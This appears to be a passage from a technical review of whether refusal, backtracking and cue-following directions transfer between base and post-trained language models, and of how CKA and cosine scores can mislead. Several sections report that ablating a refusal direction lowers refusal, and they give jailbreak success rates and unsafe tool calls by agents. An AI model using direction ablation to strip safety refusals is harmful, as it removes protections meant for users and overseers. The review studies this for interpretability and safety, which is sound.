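In Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's direction could cause and remove refusal in the base model, while the base model's direction had ratios of only 0.10 and 0.11 in the chat model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the asymmetry was clear for addition but nearly absent for ablation. Neither study tested backward transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, where forward transfer was weakest.

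Kissane and colleagues multiplied each steering vector by an adjustable coefficient, while Du and colleagues added it at its original length. Du and colleagues' method would understate forward transfer if the base model's vector is the shorter of the two. But vector length can't explain the ablation results, because ablation uses only the direction. The ablation ratios of 0.03 in Llama Instruct and 0.11 in Gemma are therefore the stronger evidence that forward transfer failed.

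### How a vector can transfer backward but not forward

The asymmetry can arise even if post-training builds no new refusal mechanism. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first reflects a request's topic and wording, and the later layers of both models use the second to determine whether to refuse. Harmless requests average (0, 0) in both models. Harmful requests average (4, 1) in the base model and (1, 8) in the chat model, because post-training has greatly increased their second coordinate.

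The mean differences are then (4, 1) for the base model and (1, 8) for the chat model, with a cosine of 0.36. Adding the chat vector to the base model raises the refusal coordinate by 8, while the base model's own vector raises it by 1. Adding the base vector to the chat model raises the coordinate by 1, while the chat model's own vector raises it by 8. If refusal rises in proportion to this coordinate, the forward transfer ratio is 1/8, or about 0.13.

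Ablation gives the same pattern. Removing the base direction from the chat model's average harmful activation leaves (−1.8, 7.3), so 91% of the refusal signal remains. Removing the chat direction from the base model's average harmful activation leaves (3.8, −0.5), so the signal is gone.

In this example, the base model's harmful activations align with the chat direction, as Arditi and colleagues found. Chat training has strengthened an existing mechanism, as Kissane and colleagues concluded. It has also changed the mean difference so much that the base vector transfers poorly, as Du and colleagues found. So a low forward ratio isn't enough to conclude that the mechanism is new.

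We could check this explanation by splitting the base vector, as in the test for unused pathways. If the base vector is weak only because most of it concerns topic and wording, the part along the chat model's direction should work once scaled to the chat vector's length.

### Harmful requests and the decision to refuse

All of these studies define the direction by the kind of request, regardless of how the model responds. This matters more in a base model. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its mean difference mostly compares harmful and harmless requests that it would answer. The Instruct model refused 98% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, so its mean difference includes both the signs of a harmful request and whatever accompanies a decision to refuse.

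Independent work supports treating harm recognition and refusal as separate. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites work finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and other work that separates recognizing a harmful request from executing a refusal. Tsatsos's probe results are also consistent with this. The Llama-3.1-8B base model's probe for harmful requests had transfer ratios of 0.95 and 0.77 in the Instruct model on two prompt sets, far above the 0.08 and 0.03 for the base model's refusal vector. The prompts, layers and extraction methods differed, so the gap is only suggestive.

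The account is incomplete, though. If the base vector represented harmfulness and the Instruct model still used that representation, adding the vector should have caused the model to refuse harmless requests as if they were harmful, but it refused only 8% of them. Either the Instruct model's refusal depends on harmfulness information along another direction, or the base vector mostly represents something else, such as the typical wording of the two datasets.

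Researchers can separate refusal from the harmfulness of the request by comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports angles of 31 to 46 degrees between the resulting direction and the usual one in five chat models (cosines of 0.86 to 0.69). The angle may be larger in a base model, which answers most harmful requests. Extracting this direction from a base model and applying it at later training stages would test whether the usual base vector fails because it mostly reflects the request.

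A model may also have several refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that steering along four distinct directions produces refusals in different styles. If post-training changes how often a model refuses in each style, the mean difference can rotate even though every underlying direction persists. The incompetent refusals that LLaMA 1's base vector produced are consistent with this.

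### Prompt formats and token positions

Du and colleagues used different prompt formats to extract the base and post-trained directions they compared. They used the official chat templates for the post-trained models and wrote their own for the base models, choosing the ones that gave the best output. In the Llama family, their selection procedure also picked a different token position for each of the three models, although always at the same layer. Part of the measured difference between the Llama directions may therefore come from reading the activations at different points in the prompt.

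This can't be the whole explanation, because the procedure picked the same layer and position for Gemma's base and chat models, and forward transfer was still weak. Gemma's formats differed slightly because the base model repeated instructions or wrote nonsense when Kissane and colleagues gave it the chat template, so both studies altered the template. The Qwen base model could handle its chat version's layout, and ablating the base direction transferred best in Qwen. That is one very small model, so it can only suggest that matching formats helps.

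A refusal direction can rotate when the context changes, even without any training. Gupta, Saha and colleagues extracted two refusal directions from each chat model, one from plain chat prompts and one from prompts that gave the model tools to call. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen3-14B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-27B, but 0.39 in Command-R-7B and 0.21 in Llama-3.1-70B.

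### The effect of the training method

Nguyen and colleagues compared post-training methods by training the same three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) separately with supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). They then extracted refusal directions at every layer from 256 pairs of prompts.

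In all three model families, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. The directions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from fine-tuning with reasoning. Resampling the prompts usually gave directions with cosine similarities above 0.9 to the originals, so sampling noise explains little of the difference. It may explain more in the early and middle layers of the Qwen models, where the similarity was 0.7 to 0.8.

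The comparison between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning is the best controlled, because both used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it was trained on 11,179 safety prompts instead. Despite this difference in data, ORPO's direction was closer to that of ordinary fine-tuning than the direction from fine-tuning with reasoning text was, which strengthens the case that the reasoning text itself had an effect.

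The methods also changed behavior by different amounts. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that includes several jailbreak techniques, 65.5% of attacks succeeded against the Llama base model. The rate was 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% after fine-tuning with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. A test that applies a vector from the base model to a post-trained model could therefore give different answers depending on which method produced the post-trained model.

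Nguyen and colleagues did not transfer any vectors between checkpoints, so their results can't show how much control a direction loses when it rotates. In the late layers of Gemma, the cosine between the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72. A vector at a cosine of 0.72 still has 72% of its length along the recipient's direction, which may be enough to steer. The SFT vector's ratios of 0.98 and 0.64 in Llama Instruct show that a refusal vector can transfer between two models with different post-training.

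The researchers steered each model with its own vector, and the best layers depended on the method. In Gemma, the mean difference was largest relative to activation size at layers 27 to 31 after supervised fine-tuning and at layers 22 to 26 after fine-tuning with reasoning. Steering the reasoning-trained model towards refusal at layers 22 to 26 cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering at the layers that mattered most when they replaced whole activations cut it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Using one fixed layer for every checkpoint could therefore understate a transferred vector's effect in some of them.

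Their repeated runs also show how much noise to expect. 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint under the same settings. The fall from 98% to 95% when Du and colleagues ablated the base direction in Llama Instruct is three responses out of 100, so the true ratio there could easily be zero.

### When a model's own direction fails the ablation test

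Gupta, Saha and colleagues found that ablating a chat model's own refusal direction does not lower refusal in every model family. They computed the mean difference between harmful and benign chat prompts and chose the layer where it was longest. They used another language model to judge whether each response was a refusal. The table gives refusal rates on harmful prompts. The last column gives the side effect on ordinary requests of ablating the model's own direction, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

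| Model | No ablation | Own direction | Random direction | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R-7B | 68% | 33% | 69% | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 33% | 47% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69% | 62% | 69% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 94% | 78% | 1.59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66% | 100% | 68% | 11.34 |

Refusal rose in Qwen and Gemma. The Gemma rate comes from a version of the direction with the model's average activation projected out, because ablating the original version made most of Gemma's output incoherent. Random directions changed refusal by at most two points, so the effects are specific to the directions chosen, but they aren't always specific to refusal. In Llama, ablating the direction of the average activation lowered refusal to 34%, a larger drop than ablating the refusal direction caused.

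These results don't establish that Qwen and Gemma lack a direction on which refusal depends. Arditi and colleagues test candidate directions for their effect on refusal and reject any whose ablation has a side effect of 0.1 or more on harmless prompts. Of the five directions selected here, only Command-R's passes that check. Activations tend to grow with depth, so choosing the longest mean difference favors late layers. All five selected layers were 81 to 84% of the way through the model. Several other layers in Qwen and Llama passed the side-effect check, but none of those examined in Mistral or Gemma did.

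Adding the direction divided the models differently. Adding it at the natural size of the difference between harmful and benign prompts made Qwen refuse 33% of benign requests and Llama 24%, while Mistral and Gemma refused at most 1%. Half of Command-R's output became incoherent. Adding and removing the direction therefore both raised refusal in Qwen.

The study tested whether refusal in chat carries over to agents, models that act by calling tools. It used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and presented each request both as plain chat and with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary tool prompts. Activation along the refusal direction was lower with tools in four of the five models, and in all five, lower activation predicted an unsafe call, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.86.

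Gupta, Saha and colleagues then reset the activation along the direction to its value for the matching chat prompt. This prevented 13 to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the model stopped calling any tool. Even within one checkpoint, the direction predicted unsafe calls well but was much less effective at controlling them.

In transfer tests, the ablation ratio is misleading for a recipient like Qwen. Removing Qwen's own direction raises refusal by 16 points, so a transferred direction with the same effect would have a ratio of 1, although neither result would show that refusal depends on the direction. The ratio is interpretable only if removing the recipient's own direction lowers refusal clearly more than removing a random one, with little effect on harmless prompts. By that standard, the SFT result does not have a usable denominator. The Llama Instruct,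 Gemma and Qwen results from Du and colleagues do, though they did not report random-direction controls.

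## When a direction is present in both models but acts in only one

A refusal vector from a chat model usually works in its base model, while the base model's vector often fails in the chat model. Studies of backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one line of thought and tries another, found the reverse. A vector from the base model makes the reasoning model backtrack, but neither that vector nor the reasoning model's own does so in the base model. Researchers often say that training "repurposed" a direction the base model already had, but a vector can fail in the base model for several other reasons.

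### A vector that makes only the reasoning model backtrack

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation. They collected the distilled model's reasoning on 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where the model backtracked, which often begin with "Wait". They ran both models on these texts. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over all the texts from the average shortly before a backtracking sentence.

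In the distilled model, the vector worked best at layer 10 when computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. A transformer can't look ahead, so these activations cannot reflect the word "Wait". Ward and colleagues used the same window for the base model.

Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model raised the share of backtracking words about as much as adding the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector raised it in the base model, so the backward transfer ratio is undefined.

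The vector also outperformed five baselines in the distilled model: the average activation, random Gaussian noise, an amplified copy of each activation, a vector from sentences that set up a problem, and a vector from sentences that made a deduction. But noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, and the text seemed to stay coherent. The distilled model may therefore backtrack more when almost anything disturbs its activations, which would explain part of the vector's effect.

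Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Without steering, GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the sentences flagged by keyword were backtracking. At the strongest steering they checked, it agreed on 48%. The keyword measure therefore exaggerates the effect of steering, but not enough to explain a large effect. If flagged sentences rose tenfold, the number GPT-4o accepted would still rise about 7.5 times. When the researchers read flagged sentences themselves, they accepted about 83%.

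They also checked whether the base model's vector simply promotes the word "wait", and found that it does not point towards the output directions for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers do point towards them, but steer less well.

The vector was a poor probe. Activations had a positive component along it in many passages without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the component was absent. Ward and colleagues infer that the direction is one of several inputs to backtracking. They tested only one reasoning model and present the result as an existence proof.

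### Other vectors can change what a base model does

Two vectors failing in a base model doesn't show that all vectors would. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors in base models to reproduce the behavior of reasoning models. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using a few learned features, on sentences from a reasoning model's output. The autoencoder sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they trained a vector to make the base model produce the reasoning model's next token at points where the two models disagreed.

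In a hybrid of the two models, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. When their next-token predictions differ, the reasoning model's activation determines which kind of step comes next, and the matching vector steers the base model. If this hybrid solves nearly as many problems as the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the steps and mainly failed to use them at the right time.

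Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models on mathematics problems. For the four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, while steering around 5 to 12% of tokens. For the four distilled models, the hybrids recovered about 11% of the gap, with almost nothing for the two smallest pairs and about 15 to 20% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter pairs. For the one model trained by both methods, the hybrid recovered about 20%.

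The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation installs new ones. Both kinds of reasoning model scored about equally well, and their sentences sorted into categories of similar quality, so the researchers attribute the gap to the vectors by elimination. However, all the reinforcement-learning models came from one project and all the distilled ones from DeepSeek, so other differences in training could have contributed. The hybrid also gets more help than a steering vector alone provides, because the reasoning model is used to choose where to intervene.

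Ward and colleagues studied a distilled model, the kind of model for which the hybrids recovered least. The two results are compatible if distillation created a new backtracking mechanism that takes a direction already in the base model as one of its inputs. The base model would then have the direction but not the mechanism.

Vectors can change a base model's behavior even more broadly. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a LessWrong post, describes training vectors at every layer of Qwen3-4B-Base on sample conversations, without changing the model's weights. The steered model answered as an AI assistant and approached the instruction-tuned version's score on 25 tasks, although it still had trouble ending its turns. The evaluation was small and graded by another language model. The vectors also had up to 276,000 trained parameters, many more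 than a single mean-difference vector, so the experiment shows what a base model can do under extensive steering but doesn't show that it has one "assistant direction".

### Attention heads that exist before post-training

Cue-following, in which a model abandons a correct answer for one suggested in the prompt, gives stronger evidence that post-training can activate an existing mechanism. Gupta and colleagues, who found that the chat template can hide this behavior in base models, also looked for the attention heads that cause it. They replaced selected heads' outputs at the last token with the same heads' outputs on the question without the cue. In three post-trained models, doing this to eight selected heads restored the correct answer in 69 to 92% of cases, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads.

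They then tested whether post-training had built the behavior into these heads' weights. In the SFT checkpoint of Tulu 3, they replaced the weights that determine what six of the heads attend to and what they write to the residual stream with the base model's. Here and in the following experiments, they measured caving as the share of prompts with a cue on which the model gave the suggested wrong answer. The rate was 0.80 before the replacement and 0.81 to 0.82 after. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 1.00 to between 0.95 and 0.99.

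The base model's weights for these heads therefore support caving about as well as the post-trained ones. As a positive control, copying the SFT model's first 12 layers into the base model raised its caving in the chat format from 0.21 to 0.90, which makes this null result more convincing. So post-training can activate the heads by changing the activations that reach them.

Gupta and colleagues next tried to reproduce this change with one vector. They averaged each model's activations over the same prompts and subtracted the base model's average from the SFT model's. The resulting direction represents the difference between two models instead of between two kinds of prompt. Adding it to the base model at layer 12, at the last token, raised caving from 0.18 to 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the SFT model. A random direction of the same expected length had no effect.

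None of the prompts used to make the vector included a cue, so the vector could not contain information about which wrong option to choose. That information must have come from a mechanism in the base model. This is evidence that the mechanism existed before post-training and that a simple change in the activations is enough to trigger it.

The comparison of 0.87 with 0.78 does not show that the steered base model fully reproduces the SFT model. Without a cue, the steered base model answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the SFT model, so some of its "caving" did not involve abandoning a correct answer. Of the 120 test items, 45 shared a question with an item used to make the vector. The direction also depends on the task, since caving reached only 0.28 when the vector was computed from general prompts instead of multiple-choice ones.

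The same heads could still become more or less influential during later stages. To study the last stage, Gupta and colleagues exchanged attention patterns between the DPO checkpoint and the reinforcement learning checkpoint made from it. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier one. They ran one checkpoint with its own weights but used the other's patterns in six middle layers, then calculated

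share moved = (susceptibility after the swap − before) ÷ (the other checkpoint's susceptibility − before).

Most of the increase in susceptibility during reinforcement learning came from changes in where the model attends. The share from these changes was 0.72 and 0.73 for the two directions in Tulu 3 8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo 2 7B.

The controls leave the location of the effect less certain than its size. Gupta and colleagues had decided beforehand that the six layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. This rule failed in Tulu, where two random sets moved 0.63 to 0.74. Both contained layer 17, which holds the head that contributes most to writing the wrong answer. The researchers then tested 20 new random sets in each model, excluding that layer and the others already implicated, and all of them moved less than 0.3. Because they noticed the role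 of layer 17 only after seeing the first results, on the same questions, the new controls are weaker evidence than meeting the original rule would have been.

### Changing how a model uses what it represents

Post-training can also change a model's answers while a probe's performance stays the same. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, could tell if a German text was written by a human or an AI. Laubrock measured class separation (d′) for both the probes and the models' answers, using the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answer words as the model's score. A negative d′ means the model ranks the two classes the wrong way round.

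The probes' median d′ ranged from 1.35 for short chat messages to 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were often close to chance or worse, and post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average.

To test whether the representation had changed, Laubrock trained a probe on one checkpoint and applied it to the other, at two places in the prompt. On activations from the text being judged, the transferred probe's d′ was on average at most 0.15 lower, at any depth, than that of a probe trained on the receiving checkpoint. On activations from the last token, where the model forms its answer, it was on average 0.7 to 1.9 lower in the upper third of the network. Newly trained probes still worked at the last token, though in four of the six model families they did worse on at least one kind of text after post-training.

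Probes transferred well on the text itself, but most of those tested on newspaper articles and textbook summaries scored the highest d′ that the number of texts allowed, so a moderate loss might not have shown. The chat messages are a better test, and there the largest loss was 0.16. Laubrock standardized each checkpoint's activations separately, so the result doesn't show whether an old threshold would still work. Laubrock also averaged forward and backward transfer, which hides any difference between them.

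Laubrock then located the change with model stitching, which combines the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, d′ on the textbook summaries was 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the SFT model. A hybrid of the first 8 base layers and the remaining SFT layers scored 0.59, and the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. Swapping the first 8 of 32 layers was therefore enough to reproduce the difference, but the reverse hybrid did worse than either original, so stitching can also introduce its own effects.

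In activation patching at layer 16, replacing the base model's activations on the text with those of the SFT model left the base model's d′ at 0.43, while replacing only its activations on the question after the text lowered d′ to −0.42. By that layer, however, the later tokens have already drawn information from the base model's own version of the text. In Apertus, the text activations carried part of the difference when Laubrock exchanged them in layers 2 to 12, but in OLMo 2 they carried none at any layer.

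Post-training improved models' use of information on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The table gives d′ for these statements, where the maximum is 4.54. Probes trained on each base model's activations reached this maximum in all six families.

| Model | Base model's answers | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Final model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
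| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | no checkpoint | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The Gemma base models rarely answered with "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models almost always answered "False", although a probe could tell every true statement from its false counterpart. Laubrock also trained probes on statements without negation and applied them to negated ones in the same model. In the base models, these probes tended to score false statements higher than true ones, with d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. Their direction seems to reflect whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure gave 0.69 and 3.05.

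Patching suggests that fine-tuning only taught Apertus to use a representation of truth the base model already had, but that it improved the representation itself in OLMo 2. In Apertus, inserting the SFT model's activations on the statement into the base model produced at most 23% of the improvement, while inserting its activations on the words after the statement produced 96% at layer 10. In OLMo 2, the SFT model's activations on the statement alone produced 82% at layer 12. The base model's remaining layers could answer correctly once they received a better representation of the statement. The probes did not detect this change because Laubrock had trained them only at the last token, where they were already perfect.

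At layer 21, Laubrock steered each model's activations along its own direction for the truth of negated statements. This shifted the answers towards the correct one by more than the control directions did in both SFT models, but not in the base models. Researchers often describe this kind of result as repurposing. The base model result is weak evidence, though, because even steering along the direction in which a base model's answers naturally varied had a larger effect than only one of the two sets of controls.

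Laubrock also varied the training data to test whether it determines how a model uses its representation. Laubrock trained several copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations, and trained some of them on an additional 1,994 judgments of whether a news article came from a human or an AI, with either correct or random labels. On unseen news articles, d′ was 4.28 with correct labels, 0.13 with random labels and −0.30 with no added judgments. On chat messages, the models trained with correct labels did worse than chance (d′ = −0.58), because features that mark AI writing in news articles can mark human writing in chats.

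The base model's news probe predicted these mistakes when applied to the chats. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. A classifier that used only words had a correlation of 0.32 with the answers of the correctly trained models. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the models to base their answers on information the base model already represented, even where it was misleading.

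Probes at the last token transferred poorly after training on either correct or random labels, although training on random labels barely changed the answers. A drop in transfer at that token shows that training reorganized the activations, but not that it changed the behavior.

### What different combinations of results support

The table lists combinations of results for a probe and a steering vector from the base model. The third column is for a probe trained from scratch on the later model. In any of these cases, the result in the first column can differ between token positions, as it did for Laubrock's authorship probes.

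| Base probe in the later model | Where the base vector controls behavior | New probe in the later model | What this supports | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Both models | Reads | Training kept the direction and its effect, as for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B | The vector acts through a pathway that the later model no longer uses |
| Reads | Later model only | Reads | Training connected existing information to a behavior | The base model can't show the behavior in the test, or is too far from showing it |
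| Reads | Base model only | Reads | Later layers stopped responding to the direction | The vector is too weak, or mostly represents something else, as the base refusal vector may |
| Reads | Neither model | Reads | The information is available but does not control the answer along this direction | The researcher steered at the wrong layer, or used a probe's weights where a mean difference would work |
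| Fails | Neither model, or base model only | Reads | The information moved to another direction | The prompt format, token position or scale of the activations differed |
| Reads poorly | Later model only | Not tested | The direction can trigger a behavior without marking when it occurs, as in backtracking | The behavior is easy to trigger by any disturbance |
| Fails | Neither model | Fails | The later model has lost the information, or no longer represents it linearly | There were too few examples, or the layer was wrong |

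A missing effect in this table is informative only if the test could have detected one. For a vector, this means showing that some other intervention produces the behavior in the same model under the same prompts. For a probe, it means checking that performance is below the maximum, since a change like the one in OLMo 2 may not show up if the probe scores perfectly at both stages.

### Does a one-sided effect show repurposing?

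Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training repurposed a direction in the base model. Four claims have to be true for this conclusion to follow from their results:

- The base model represents something relevant to backtracking along the direction.
- The vector's effect in the reasoning model is specific to that representation.
- The vector fails in the base model because the later layers there do not connect the direction to backtracking.
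- The reasoning model uses the direction when nobody is steering it.

The vector from the base model caused more backtracking than vectors for deductions or for setting up a problem, which is fair evidence that the base model represents something relevant. Obtaining a vector would be weak evidence by itself, because a mean difference always produces one. Given its larger effect, this vector must reflect something that distinguishes the passages before backtracking. It is unclear what, because the base model was processing text that the distilled model had written. The vector might represent uncertainty, an approaching dead end or the wording that tends to precede one.

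The evidence for a specific effect is weaker because Gaussian noise also raised the use of "Wait". Researchers could strengthen it by comparing the vector with many random vectors of the same length, and by having people or a language model judge the steered texts.

The failure in the base model is the hardest result to interpret because Ward and colleagues counted words in each model's output. The same change in a word's odds can change its count greatly in one model and hardly at all in another. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 1 in 50 at the start of a sentence in the distilled model and 1 in 100,000 in the base model, and the vector multiplies its odds by 50 in both. The probability rises to about 1 in 2 in the distilled model but only about 1 in 2,000 in the base model. The vector would seem to work only in the distilled model, even though the later layers respond to it equally in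 both.

Measuring the change in the log-probability of "Wait" would test this. A base model may also express the same tendency in other ways, such as starting a new solution without announcing it, which a count of "wait" and "hmm" would miss.

A more direct test would be model stitching, which here means joining the base model's layers up to 10 to the distilled model's remaining layers, then adding the base model's vector at layer 10. If this hybrid backtracks, the distilled model's later layers are responsible for the response. If it doesn't, changes in how the later layers use the direction are not enough on their own to explain the result, and the vector needs something that the distilled model's earlier layers supply.

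Ward and colleagues do not report removing the direction from the distilled model, so it is unknown whether the model relies on it for ordinary backtracking. The evidence for cue-following is better, because when Gupta and colleagues reset the heads' outputs in models that were following cues without steering, the models mostly recovered the correct answers. The case for repurposing would be much stronger if removing the backtracking direction from the distilled model reduced backtracking more than removing random directions did, while leaving the rest of its reasoning intact. A null result would be less conclusive, since Ward and colleagues suspect that several directions contribute.

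## Comparing transfer results with similarity scores

Many studies of post-training compare checkpoints by computing a similarity score from the two models' activations, without moving a probe or a vector between them. This requires no steered text and often no labelled prompts. But the score alone is not enough to conclude that a mechanism persisted or that training replaced it, because a copied vector can fail when the score is perfect and work when it is close to zero.

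### Cosine, CKA and reconstruction

Cosine similarity compares two directions, such as the mean difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests before and after post-training. It doesn't account for how much activations vary along each direction.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of activations. Kornblith, Norouzi, Lee and Hinton introduced it for neural networks in 2019, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The researcher runs the same inputs through both models and stores the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version of the score is

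CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. XᵀY records how strongly each coordinate of one model varies together with each coordinate of the other, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. The two models can have different widths. CKA leaves out where anything lies in the activation space, which is exactly what a copied vector depends on.

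Reconstruction tests whether a sparse autoencoder's features still describe a model's activations after post-training. The researcher trains the autoencoder on the base model, freezes it and measures how well it reconstructs the post-trained model's activations. The fraction of variance unexplained is the squared error divided by the activations' total variance. It is 0 when reconstruction is perfect and 1 when it is no better than replacing every activation with the average. It doesn't measure whether the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct affects the model's output.

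Researchers can compute all three scores without running the later layers, so the scores don't measure how a direction affects those layers.

### A rotation that leaves CKA at 1

Suppose a donor model's activations have two coordinates. One class averages (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0), and within each class the activations have variance 1 in every direction. The donor's best probe has weights (1, 0). The recipient's activations are the donor's rotated by an angle θ.

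The rotation multiplies Y by a matrix that preserves lengths, so ‖XᵀY‖, ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are all equal and CKA is exactly 1 at every angle. The frozen probe does worse as the angle θ grows, because the class averages are 2 cos θ apart along its weights. Its AUC is Φ(2 cos θ ÷ √2), by the conversion used earlier for Tsatsos's probes.

| Rotation | CKA | Cosine between the mean differences | Recipient's own probe, AUC | Frozen probe, AUC |
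|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 90° | 1 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

At a rotation of 180 degrees, the frozen probe's AUC is 0.08, so it ranks nearly all pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order, even though CKA is still 1. A copied steering vector also fails under rotation. If the recipient's later layers have rotated with its activations, adding the donor's mean difference has half the intended effect at 60 degrees and none at 90 degrees.

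The CKA score is correct for what it measures. The recipient keeps all the information, as the AUC of its own probe shows, and if its later layers have rotated too, it behaves exactly like the donor. The only change is that the old vector no longer works. The score is therefore enough for a researcher who wants to know whether the information survived, but not for an auditor who wants to keep using an old detector.

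The cosine falls with this rotation, but a probe can still transfer well after a moderate fall. Tsatsos's safety directions rotated by up to 35 degrees, which gives a cosine as low as 0.82, and the base models' probes still worked almost as well on the successor models.

### Scores that a few coordinates decide

Real activations vary far more in some coordinates than in others, and linear CKA gives the high-variance ones most of the weight. Suppose two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. Fine-tuning leaves the first alone and replaces the second with values unrelated to the old ones. The score is

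CKA = 100² ÷ (100² + 1²) = 0.9999.

If the second coordinate held the property of interest, a probe that reads it now performs at chance. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the similarity score would lower it to 0.5, which would at least show that something changed.

The opposite error is just as easy to construct. Take the two classes from the rotation example, without any rotation, and let post-training add a third coordinate that was constant in the donor. It has a variance of 100 and nothing to do with the classes. The variances of the other two coordinates are 2 (including the distance between the classes) and 1, so

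CKA = (2² + 1²) ÷ (√(2² + 1²) × √(2² + 1² + 100²)) = 0.02.

The frozen probe gives the third coordinate no weight, and its AUC is still 0.92.

Raw cosines between directions can mislead in the same way as cosines between activations. Suppose the mean difference is (30, 1, 0) in the donor and (30, 0, 1) in the recipient, with a within-class standard deviation of 60 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the others. The raw cosine is 0.999, but the first coordinate hardly separates the classes because a gap of 30 is small relative to a standard deviation of 60. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation gives (0.5, 2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 2), with a cosine of 0.06. This rescaled cosine is the better guide to transfer, since a probe trained on the donor would have an AUC of 0.93 on the donor and 0.53 on the recipient. As with a frozen probe, the standard deviations should come from one checkpoint.

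### Vectors with a high cosine and different effects

Even a cosine computed on properly scaled coordinates describes only the vectors. In their backtracking experiments, Ward and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.74 between the base model's vector and the reasoning model's, which they take to suggest that the two vectors capture the same representation. Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither did so in the base model. The cosine couldn't have predicted this difference because it is the same whichever model receives the vectors.

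A cosine of 0.74 in 4,096 dimensions is far above chance, but chance is a weak baseline for two models with shared ancestry. Ward and colleagues also computed both vectors from the same passages, so anything those passages have in common raises the similarity. A more demanding baseline would be the cosine between the two models' vectors for an unrelated contrast in the same texts. This matters because Tsatsos's control directions turned about as much as the safety direction did.

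In the cue-following experiments, ranking by cosine similarity and ranking by effect gave opposite orders. Gupta and colleagues compared the vector that raised the Llama-3.1-8B base model's caving to 87% with two others. The first came from the base model alone and was the difference between its average activations with and without eight ordinary dialogue turns before the prompt. The second was the vector they had computed from general prompts instead of multiple-choice questions.

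At layer 12, the dialogue vector had a cosine of 0.64 with the effective vector and produced caving on 53% of prompts. The vector from general prompts had a slightly higher cosine, 0.70, but produced caving on only 28%. A random vector gave 18%, the same as no vector. Above that baseline, the dialogue vector had about half the effect of the effective vector, and the vector from general prompts had about a seventh.

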